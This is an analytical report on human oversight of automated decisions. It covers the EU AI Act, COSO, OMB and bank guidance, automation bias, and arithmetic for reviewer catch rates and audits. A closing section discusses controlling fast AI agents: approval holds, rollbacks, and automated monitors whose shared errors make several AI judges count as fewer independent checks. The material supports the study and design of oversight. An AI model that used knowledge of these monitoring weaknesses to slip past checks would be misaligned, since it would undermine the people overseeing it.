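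The old wording did not define a sufficient level either, but it did refer to a result. Under the new wording, a suitable measure could plausibly be a short text like the one that made Estonian students more suspicious but no better at spotting wrong advice. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), enforcement can begin in practice only in countries that have set up their authority.

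For high-risk systems, Article 26 will require more of deployers than Article 4 does. They will have to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they will have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 will require the provider to analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and deployers may supply some of that data. Providers no longer have to follow a Commission template when they plan this monitoring, as Mondaq reports.

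Neither article requires an independent auditor, and a deployer can tell the provider only about the errors it has noticed. The benefits office would not report the 80 wrong decisions it sends out each month, because its caseworkers accepted the recommendations behind them.

According to Legal 500, these duties apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy an existing recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the duties applying. The benefits office could not rely on this, because a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

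### Who answers for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They object that it puts the explicit duty on providers, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. Psychologists have linked automation bias to interface design, but also to tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment. A provider can redesign the interface or add a warning to the manual, but it cannot reduce a caseworker's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to tell people that the bias exists.

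They also doubt that anyone can enforce a duty to make people "aware". Courts do establish other states of mind, such as criminal intent, but here the natural evidence would be that automation bias had occurred. One wrong decision rarely proves that, since the caseworker may have read the file carefully and misjudged it. Showing a pattern takes many decisions, and re-enacting the work as an experiment after a dispute would probably cost too much.

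Judging whether an overseer made a mistake also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose provider treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as unfair. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails the test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, so a court might not adopt the provider's test. It is therefore unclear whether an overseer who accepted the tool's list made a mistake.

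Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that measures that fail to make people aware of automation bias do not meet this requirement. They also find it plausible to read Article 26 as obliging deployers to address automation bias as far as they control its causes. On that reading, the division of duties makes sense because the provider is responsible for the design and the deployer for the workplace.

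A regulator could then ask whether three minutes is enough to review a claim, or whether managers forbid overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres. It would not need to prove what any caseworker was thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions. Planted errors would give stronger evidence, because they supply many decisions and a known right answer, both of which are missing after a dispute. If reviewers caught a third of the planted errors, their office would struggle to show that its oversight was effective, whatever the psychological cause.

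This reply is stronger for benefit calculations than for fairness in hiring, where the right answer may remain disputed. It also depends on deployers running tests that Article 26 does not explicitly require, and on courts reading the text generously. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and the postponement leaves time to add this. The reference should cover more than automation bias, because a rule aimed at this bias alone may, they warn, encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. In the benefits office, where only 2% of outputs are wrong, excessive overriding could easily do more harm than automation bias.

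Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision was decisively based on an automated one, even though a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions in this sense. A deployer therefore has a legal reason to find out, well before December 2027, how often its reviewers actually make the decision.

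### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Accountants and auditors already use COSO's framework, so its AI guidance, though not law, may affect their work sooner than the postponed EU duties. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026, applies the framework's 17 principles to AI that produces text, code or analysis, including agents. Because these systems can produce output that is wrong but sounds confident, the guidance recommends treating each output as a claim that needs evidence.

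The amount of human checking should match the risk. COSO tells organisations to consider the effect of a possible error, how quickly the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. By this reasoning, a draft that a colleague will rewrite needs less checking than a payment that leaves the bank within seconds.

The guidance also distinguishes two kinds of review that would look identical in an approval log. If AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the result after looking only at the AI's output, management is relying on the AI. Management is not relying on it if the manager repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries. When management relies on the AI, COSO expects the organisation to meet the full standard of evidence for controls over financial reporting, including records of the prompt, settings and model version.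 A caseworker who reads only the system's summary of a claimant's payslips would be relying on the AI in the same way.

Training should depend on a person's role. Most staff need to know what uses are acceptable and when to pass a problem on, while managers should be able to interpret measures of a model's performance. COSO also wants the people who carry out controls to be able to identify errors, but its sample training metrics cover only completion, not skill.

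COSO's advice on monitoring is better. It recommends separate evaluations alongside continuous monitoring, which may miss a slow decline in accuracy. These evaluations can include testing the model on past and hypothetical data and reviewing how effective the "control operators" are. In the benefits office those operators are the caseworkers, so testing them with planted errors would be one way to follow this advice.

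### Both kinds of control in one reconciliation

In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent reconciles accounts by matching entries in two sets of records. It posts a match to the books automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and a record of the evidence, followed by a sample check of accuracy.

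If the unwanted event is a wrong posting, the threshold, the human review and the approval rule are preventive controls. The sample check is detective, and so is periodically repeating reconciliations by hand, another measure COSO recommends for this kind of work. COSO also recommends separating the people who can change the settings from those who review the results.

A hypothetical example illustrates why the process needs both preventive and detective oversight. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 matches a month and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. Someone then lowers the threshold to shorten the queue, so 1,000 matches a month that used to go to a person now post automatically, and 5% of them are wrong.

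| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Matches posted automatically | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Errors among them | 90 | 140 |
| Matches sent to a person | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 200 | 150 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong postings in total | 130 | 170 |

The change adds 40 wrong postings a month, but it would look like a success on the usual metrics. The queue is half as long, people probably clear it faster, and reviewers miss fewer errors. The age of unresolved exceptions, one of COSO's sample metrics for this work, would probably improve too.

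A general sample would hardly reveal the damage either. An auditor checking 600 automatic postings should expect three errors before the change and four or five after it. But a sample of 200 taken only from the newly automatic matches should contain about ten errors. The sample check after a change is therefore far more useful if it covers the cases the change affected. The approval rule might have prevented the problem if the people approving the new threshold had asked for such a test first.

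### US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules for federal agencies in its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, somebody's rights, safety or access to public services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions about federal benefits and jobs. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

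OMB's training rule is more specific than the EU's. Agencies must provide periodic training, assessment and oversight for AI operators, and the training should be specific to the system and how staff use it. This is consistent with the argument for teaching caseworkers where their own system fails. But OMB does not define a passing result, so an agency could test its staff only on the manual.

Agencies also have to test a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards, with testing and periodic human review "where feasible". An independent reviewer, someone inside the agency who took no part in the system's development, reviews the impact assessment, a document on the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The reviewer does not have to decide any cases again. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, by Collins (2026), reports that GAO found OMB's guidance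 did not clearly explain how to audit systems that process sensitive information.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results from inquiries to 28 agencies. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses.

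An agency can also avoid these duties by having a person review the output. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that several uses of AI in hiring, including résumé screening, are generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The condition, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, is that the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record instead of relying solely on the AI's summary.

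OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argues that agencies had been too cautious in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. The exemption from high-impact status depends on careful review by officials, and its condition is a sensible description of good review. But once an agency classifies a tool as not high-impact, OMB's memorandum no longer requires it to train and assess those officials or to monitor the tool. These duties would help to show whether the review is careful. Under the same memorandum, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

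The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. Providers can decide for themselves that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can undermine that review, that no authority checks the provider's judgement beforehand, and that Article 14 does not apply to systems exempted in this way.

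### Bank supervisors

US bank supervisors have long asked banks to check their statistical models, including those that score applicants for credit. Their main text, SR 11-7, dated from 2011. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

This guidance is strongest on detective controls. It describes validating a model, normally before a bank first uses it, and monitoring it as conditions change. It also describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. If hospitals had followed similar advice, more of them might have discovered early how poorly the first Epic sepsis model worked on their own patients.

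The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. If a bank's internal auditors are involved, they generally evaluate whether the bank manages model risk rigorously, rather than repeat the validation. Someone independent therefore reviews how the checking is done, which neither the four EU articles nor the federal memorandum requires for a system in use.

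But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it covers a conventional model that scores a loan application but not a language model that summarises the application for the loan officer. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use the excluded systems.

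The guidance also focuses on the model rather than the people who use it. It says that users benefit from understanding a model's limitations, but outcomes analysis does not measure how often a loan officer wrongly overrides a sound score or accepts a bad one.

### Where the duties leave gaps

The regimes differ most in what they require after training has taken place and monitoring has begun.

| Regime | Training | Monitoring | Independent check of the system in use | Measure of how well reviewers catch errors |
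|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 4, 14, 26 and 72 | Literacy measures for all staff; "necessary" training for overseers of high-risk systems | By deployer and provider | Not required by these articles | None specified |
| OMB | Periodic and system-specific | Where feasible | Only of the impact assessment | Staff assessment, with no set standard |
| Federal Reserve | Little beyond understanding a model's limitations | Yes, with outcomes analysis | Effective challenge, but not enforceable | None specified |
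| COSO | Depends on the role | Continuous | Separate evaluations, but voluntary | Review of control operators, with no set standard |

New York City's hiring law has almost the opposite gap. It requires an independent audit every year but no training for the people who use the tool.

These gaps make compliance a poor guide to performance. The benefits office could train and quiz every caseworker and review its monitoring figures each month without learning its catch rate.

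The vague wording leaves room for better evidence. OMB's rule does not stop an agency from using planted errors to assess its operators, and an EU deployer could use results from the same kind of test to show that its overseers have the "necessary" competence. Until a regulator or court sets a minimum catch rate, however, each organisation has to decide what rate is good enough.

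## How to combine preparation and audit

The share of AI errors that the benefits office's reviewers need to catch depends partly on how soon an audit would reveal the ones they miss. Practice sessions and audits share one budget, so caseworkers who spend more hours practising have fewer hours to decide sampled claims again. Government auditors, accounting researchers, a critic of public algorithms and a market research firm have given conflicting advice relevant to how to divide that time.

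### Prevention first

GAO puts preventive controls first because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources and work well against fraud and improper payments. If an agency prevents a wrong payment, it doesn't have to recover the money. The 2025 revision of the Green Book put more emphasis on this order, according to GAO's summary of the changes. Managers may still want both kinds of control where the risk is high. If a preventive control would work better but they cannot implement it, which GAO thinks is rare, they should strengthen their detective controls and carry them out sooner.

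The audit office of Qatar University agrees that detective controls usually cost more, but calls them essential. Some errors cannot be prevented, and detective controls also measure how well the preventive ones work.

The premise about cost is doubtful when the preventive control is a person checking AI outputs. Software that matches a claimant's identity against a register costs almost nothing per claim, but proper live review of the office's 10,000 monthly claims takes 2,500 hours. Deciding a sample of 300 claims again, at an hour each, takes 300 hours. If the number of claims doubled, live review would take 5,000 hours, but the office would still learn as much from a sample of 300. In human oversight, the detective control is therefore often cheaper. However, a sample leads to only a few reversals, while live review that catches 60% of wrong decisions stops 120 of them a month.

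Two days of training a year for the 17 caseworkers who do the reviews would take 34 working days, which looks small by comparison. But training only has an effect through the review hours the office already pays for, so an office that allows three minutes a claim will get little from it.

### Restricting staff is not the same as training them

"Preventive" covers measures that affect staff in very different ways. The Quaestor lists employee training alongside software fields that accept only certain characters. Training is meant to improve people's judgement while leaving them free to act, whereas the restricted fields take a choice away.

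In *The Effects of Preventive and Detective Controls on Employee Performance and Motivation*, Christ, Emett and colleagues (2012) tested restrictive controls. Their experiment compared a preventive control, which stopped people from doing the wrong thing, with detective controls, which let them do it and told them either promptly or after a delay. Detective controls with prompt feedback improved performance without reducing motivation, whereas the preventive control reduced motivation.

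The result is more relevant to software that blocks an override until a supervisor approves it than to training for caseworkers. Such software may prevent some wrongful overrides, but it could also discourage the people whose motivation live review depends on. The result is not evidence against training, since nobody in the experiment lost motivation from being taught something. It also favours telling caseworkers about a missed error the same day rather than in an annual report. However, the people in the experiment were controlling their own work, while reviewers of AI are looking for a machine's mistakes.

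Later work by some of the same researchers limits how far this finding applies. *The Effects of Different Types of Internal Controls on Employee Self-Control* (Allen, Heninger and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with 462 participants. Preventive controls, detective controls with immediate feedback and detective controls with delayed feedback made no difference to self-control or ethical judgement. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the earlier one measured performance and motivation, but the later one does not support the idea that restrictions make staff less scrupulous.

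Feedback may also work better than a second bonus. In two experiments reported in *Compensation or feedback*, Christ, Emett and colleagues (2016) found that people paid for two aspects of a task divided their attention between them. They could perform better when paid for one aspect and given feedback on the other. Caseworkers have to be both quick and accurate, but Robodebt's targets suggest that the office should not pay for speed, and individual catch rates are too uncertain to base pay on. A flat salary with feedback on errors may therefore be the safest arrangement.

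### Green's case against relying on individuals

Ben Green questions whether organisations should count on individual reviewers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies, which assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they cannot, and that training does not do enough to change this. A policy that relies on them anyway creates a false sense of security, under which agencies adopt faulty algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the harm. Discussing bans on Gmail accounts, Green also said that the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, University of Michigan Ford School, 2025).

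Green would therefore move the burden to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm for a given decision and show with empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could not adopt the system without approval. Green also wants agencies to monitor how staff override the algorithm once it is in use.

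The claim that people cannot do the job is too strong as a general rule. The call workers in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores, and practice with missed alarms helped the students in the life-support experiment. Green's conclusion still holds, because an agency that believes its reviewers are an exception can test them. Before signing the contract, it could give its caseworkers old claims with planted errors, and buy the system only if they catch enough of them. Without such a test, an office learns the catch rate after deployment, if ever.

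Institutions' checks can also miss problems. New York City's enforcement department found one problem in 32 bias audits, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. Approval before adoption does not cover a housing rule that changes a year later. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of the democratic stage, though its board could refuse to approve a system without the same evidence.

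### From checking transactions to supervising processes

IDC, a market research firm, expects companies to rely less on case-by-case checking because of volume. According to Cyprus Mail, IDC's survey found that 24% of organisations had AI agents in production in their finance functions, and that finance respondents had introduced agents into 56% of their processes. Depending on the task, 70% to 74% of finance and accounting respondents either reviewed only exceptions or kept a person involved in most decisions.

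IDC thinks this checking can create a false sense of security. Large volumes of decisions overload people, who then miss warnings. Long periods without trouble make them less alert, so they approve decisions without checking them properly. IDC expects a gradual move to a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which staff design, monitor and improve automated processes, investigate errors and repair their causes. The IDC presentation *Capitalizing on agentic workflows to enable new work models* (Loomis, 2025) describes people in such roles as "operators, supervisors and architects".

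Much of this is a shift from live review to monitoring and audit. The argument about volume is convincing, but the one about alertness applies to monitoring too, since someone watching a dashboard that has shown no problems for a year may stop looking carefully. IDC's forecast describes where companies are heading, and the survey figures do not show that supervising a process catches more errors than checking transactions.

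People in the new role also need to be able to do the old one. Shilpi Handa, an IDC analyst, argues in Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills* (2026) that automation increases the need for people who can tell whether an AI did its task correctly. Someone who has never decided a benefit claim will struggle to work out why the system gets irregular earnings wrong.

### A model of a persistent fault

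Simple arithmetic shows how live review and audit combine. When a fault persists until somebody corrects it,

wrong decisions = extra wrong outputs per month × (1 − catch rate) × months until correction.

Training affects the second term and auditing affects the third. Suppose a fault raises the benefits office's error rate from 2% to 6%, which adds 400 wrong outputs a month. Annual audits would find the fault after six months on average, and quarterly audits after a month and a half.

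| Average delay | Wrong decisions at a 40% catch rate | Wrong decisions at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,440 | 960 |
| 1.5 months | 360 | 240 |

Each measure saves fewer decisions when the other is strong. Raising reviewers' catch rate from 40% to 60% saves 480 decisions if the office audits once a year, but only 120 if it audits every quarter. Quarterly audits save 1,080 decisions when reviewers catch 40% and 720 when they catch 60%. An office that already does one well should therefore usually spend any extra time on the other.

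The formula covers only persistent faults, which makes auditing look better than it is. The office also makes 200 ordinary errors a month, many of them isolated mistakes that no repair would remove. The same rise in the catch rate would stop 480 of these ordinary errors a year. With annual audits and one serious fault a year, better training would prevent 960 wrong decisions a year, and a switch to quarterly audits would prevent 1,080. With one such fault every five years, training would prevent an average of 576 a year and quarterly audits 216. A deployer with a stable system and stable rules therefore has more reason to invest in its reviewers than one whose vendor updates the model every month.

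The model makes two important simplifications. It ignores wrongful overrides, which overstates the benefit of training, because even a small rise in them can cancel a large gain in the catch rate. It also assumes that the first audit after the fault begins always finds it. If each audit finds the fault with probability *d*, the office can expect (1 − *d*) / *d* failed audits before one succeeds. Auditors who see the system's recommendation first, and defer to it as caseworkers do, might have only a 40% chance of noticing that the error rate has tripled. That means 1.5 failed audits on average, which adds four and a half months on a quarterly schedule. The total delay is then six months, the same as with a reliable annual audit.

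Slow correction has the same effect. At a 60% catch rate, another 160 wrong decisions get through every month between the audit report and the correction, so an office that takes three months to act on a quarterly audit loses most of the benefit of auditing quarterly.

For some errors, either preparation or audit does little to reduce the harm. If each wrongful refusal looks defensible and only a comparison of hundreds of files would expose the fault, caseworkers may catch almost none, whatever their training. Nearly all 400 would then go out each month until auditors found the pattern. If the harm comes from a single error that nobody can undo, such as an operation on a healthy organ, auditing sooner afterwards would not reduce it.

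Over several years, each measure also makes the other more effective, which the formula leaves out. Audits show trainers which claims the system gets wrong, and when caseworkers record why they overrode a recommendation, auditors can use those reasons to decide what to examine.

### When every check misses the same error

The multiplication works only if the auditor can see what the reviewer missed. Suppose the benefits office receives employers' wage reports through a data feed, and the feed starts to record some wages under the wrong month. The system bases its recommendations on this data, caseworkers check them against the same data, and auditors use it again when they re-decide a sample of claims. Of the 400 extra errors a month, 300 come from the misdated wages, and both caseworkers and auditors miss them because the records they use contain the same mistake.

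At a 60% catch rate with quarterly audits, the model predicts 240 wrong decisions from the whole fault. But the 300 hidden errors go out every month, or 3,600 in a year, until someone outside the office complains loudly enough. Neither more training nor more frequent audits would reduce that number. The audit would also estimate the error rate at 3% when it is actually 6%. With a sample of 300 decisions and an alarm set at 12 errors, the alarm would go off only about one time in five, so even the 100 visible errors could continue for months.

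The call workers in Allegheny County avoided this trap because the fault had not reached the records they could look up.

Checks often fail together even when people built them separately. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a classic software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are harder, so different designs fail on the same ones. In medicine, a doctor and an AI may both misjudge an ambiguous case.

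Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without the model, the model diagnoses the same cases, and evaluators compare both with an agreed correct answer. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or about 0.71% of cases. The 1.5% in the example is 2.1 times that, so the second opinion is much less useful than it would be if the errors were independent.

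Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. Most deployers don't have enough data to test this formally. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. A smaller comparison could still show where joint errors cluster, and the hospital could avoid using the AI for those cases. Amoei and colleagues also warn that the overlap can grow. An updated model may be more accurate on average while its remaining errors shift to the cases that clinicians find hardest.

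Independent checks can also stop being independent when one checker sees the other's answer. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the AI's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. This supports having each party record its judgement before seeing the other's, and sending disagreements to another clinician who has seen neither judgement.

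None of this would expose the faulty wage feed. If the officials who establish the "correct" decisions also use the feed, they will make the same errors as the AI system and count its wrong decisions as correct. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an essay on AI systems that review AI-written code, separates two requirements. Reviewers should differ from one another, and they need an outside reference to check against. A second team of auditors would meet only the first requirement. To meet the second, the benefits office could ask claimants or employers for the original payslips in a small sample of cases. With 3% of claims affected, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim.

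### Rare decisions that cannot be undone

Suppose a hospital uses AI to help decide on 50 organ removals a year. If 2% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, it makes one error a year. Almost all of the oversight effort should come before the operation, because a later audit cannot restore the organ.

Auditing would also give little warning about the next patient. Suppose the hospital had experts decide all 50 cases again at the end of the year and investigated if they found three or more errors. If the error rate had tripled to 6%, there would be a 42% chance that they found fewer than three. The hospital would learn more by testing reviewers on simulated cases containing planted errors, and by looking into every recommendation that a surgeon rejected without waiting for a yearly total.

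With so few decisions, the hospital can have a second person review each one. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of the errors will let only 16% past them both if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they miss the same ones. The second reviewer should therefore work from the original scans and record a decision before seeing either the AI's or the first reviewer's. Training should focus on the kinds of case where the AI is known to fail, and the expense of more elaborate practice sessions is easier to justify when a single error can do so much harm.

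### High-volume decisions that can be reversed

A company that uses AI to code 10,000 supplier invoices a month is in nearly the opposite position. Suppose 2% are wrong and correcting each one takes ten minutes. Reviewing every invoice for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours and prevent 120 of the 200 errors. Correcting those 120 afterwards would take 20 hours, provided someone found them. The company should therefore put most of its effort into finding errors quickly through frequent samples and reconciliations, and start repairs as soon as a pattern appears. Suppliers will report underpayments without much prompting, so the samples should focus more on overpayments.

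People still have to handle exceptions, and how well they do so depends partly on how the software presents them. According to Cyprus Mail, IDC recommends placing the AI's information next to the original documents, grouping related alerts into one incident and keeping prominent warnings for genuine exceptions. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) describes anti-money-laundering teams in banks that receive more alerts than they can examine well. Automating the low-priority alerts could free these teams for the critical ones. The bank would have to sample the automated alerts too, to find critical cases that the software had wrongly treated as low-priority.

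Benefit decisions fall between the hospital and invoice cases in how fully errors can be reversed. The office can reverse a wrongful refusal on paper, but paying the money three months late does not undo an eviction. It could therefore review only refusals before they take effect, and leave awards to software checks and regular samples. Refusals make up 3,000 of its 10,000 monthly recommendations and contain 140 of the 200 errors. Reviewing only these would take 750 hours instead of 2,500 and, at a 60% catch rate, would stop 84 wrong decisions instead of 120. This means 36 more wrongful awards would go through each month, and the office should weigh the distress to people who have to repay them against the hours saved.

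### AI agents that outpace their reviewers

Both kinds of control are less reliable for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that reviewing its outputs afterwards misses some errors. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while they work. But an agent may work too fast for anyone to follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency switches and rollbacks may also fail, and that some actions cannot be undone.

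*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four methods that software developers combine: setting limits and instructions beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. When an agent is too fast to watch, more depends on the limits and on how soon someone reviews the result.

Suppose an agent decides all 10,000 of the month's benefit claims in one night, after the fault has raised its error rate from 2% to 6%. By morning it has made 600 wrong decisions, 400 of them because of the fault, and no caseworker has seen any. The office could hold every letter and payment for a day while caseworkers decide a random sample of 100 claims again. At 15 minutes each this takes 25 hours, so four people could finish in a working day. If the office cancels any run in which they find five or more errors, it has a 72% chance of stopping a run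 with a 6% error rate and a 37% chance at 4%. It would also cancel about one in 20 runs with the normal 2% error rate.

This is the same sampling an audit would use, but checking the sample before the letters go out makes it preventive. It depends on delaying the letters, which the office can do only where a day's wait is harmless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, includes added delay among its controls for agents that outpace reviewers. It also includes limits based on reviewers' capacity, sorting actions by how reversible they are, authority to stop an agent and roll back its work, and deliberately introduced failures to test the reviewers.

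Pausing every action for human review would remove much of the reason for using an agent, so *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends letting routine work continue within declared limits and pausing only where human judgement could change the outcome. To make these pauses less disruptive, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which of the agent's planned steps depend on the paused action and suspends only those. For example, while a caseworker decides whether to stop a payment, the agent could keep requesting documents for other claims but could not send the letter announcing the stop.

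An agent has to request approval before it takes an irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request made afterwards "notification rather than control". The survey recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the system recovers, rather than by whether an approval button exists.

Only automated monitors can review every action an agent takes as fast as it acts. Salgado-Criado argues that organisations should settle what oversight has to achieve before asking who performs it, and should use machines where they outperform people in speed, reliability, cost and precision. Machines are clearly faster, but adding more of them improves reliability less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*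 (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes. An office that has nine monitors approve each payment should therefore not count them as nine separate checks, and it still needs people to compare a sample of approved payments with evidence that none of the models produced.

An agent's actions may also have effects outside the organisation. Reid and colleagues explain that a deployer has fewer controls available once its agent deals with agents that other organisations govern. The benefits office can restore its own file after a mistake, but it cannot make a landlord's system withdraw an eviction notice that followed from a stopped payment. The office should treat decisions with such outside effects as irreversible and require a person to approve them beforehand, even if its own software can undo them.
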